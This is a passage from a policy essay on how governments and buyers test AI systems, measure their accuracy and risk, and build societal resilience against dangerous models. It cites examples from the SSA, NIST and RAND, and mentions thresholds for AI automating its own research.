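In the US, guidance from the White House budget office already tells federal agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before using it and to monitor it afterwards, and their contracts must not prevent this. A new administration can withdraw that guidance, however. Private buyers have less protection. Ho and colleagues describe an AI company that offered a law school a licence forbidding any "test or review" of its product. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations.

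Whoever runs a trial still has to choose what to measure. The Social Security Administration aims to process initial disability claims in 215 days and is using automation to reduce its backlog. According to Ho and colleagues, the agency's plan contains almost nothing about how it will check the accuracy of the automated steps. If the agency measured only speed, it could count a tool that wrongly rejected claims as a success.

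Different observers can also judge the same system differently. In a NIST pilot of seven AI applications, testers used the systems and experts reviewed the results. On one measure of risk, testers rated one application 5.0 out of 10, while experts rated it 3.6. For another, experts saw more risk than testers did, 3.5 against 2.2.

Trials work much better for a program that handles benefit claims than for a model that might help attackers. Officials can't randomly assign criminals to receive a hacking tool, and if a trial release went badly, the trial itself would have caused the harm. Studies with volunteers avoid this problem, but they are slow and can be inconclusive, as the laboratory trial with novices was.

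### Resilience

Governments can also prepare society to cope with dangerous models, whichever company makes them. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and wants it to be the central goal of AI policy. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience to cyberattacks includes fixing vulnerable software and being able to restore systems quickly.

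These defences work against an attacker who uses a downloaded Chinese model that no American official can withdraw, and against one who uses no AI at all. They also require less precise test results than a licensing system does. British ministers' advice to businesses after the Mythos evaluation, for example, didn't depend on the exact success rate.

AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments have invested too little in resilience because the US federal government is slow to make ordinary policy and because officials find it easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large. The need for resilience may be growing in some places. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that the operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against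 its risks.

The journalist Derek Thompson thinks resilience may not be enough, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers didn't expect. He thinks this could justify restrictions on what companies release. Resilience also takes time, and a water company can't replace its old control systems in the few months between models. Briefly restricting a model while defenders use it to fix their systems could therefore support resilience, and officials would need some test to decide which models to restrict.

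Resilience also requires measurement. A government with a limited budget has to choose between protecting hospitals from hackers and preparing for a pandemic, and the right choice depends partly on what models will be able to do and when. It also has to find out whether its defences work, for instance by running exercises or measuring how long organisations take to fix known flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to test frequently whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, because they want early warning if AI starts to automate its own development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI research is never fully automated, and resilience is among their priorities. But their plan for slowing the riskiest research, if governments ever need to, begins with thresholds for when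 automation becomes dangerous, and someone would have to measure whether a company had crossed them.
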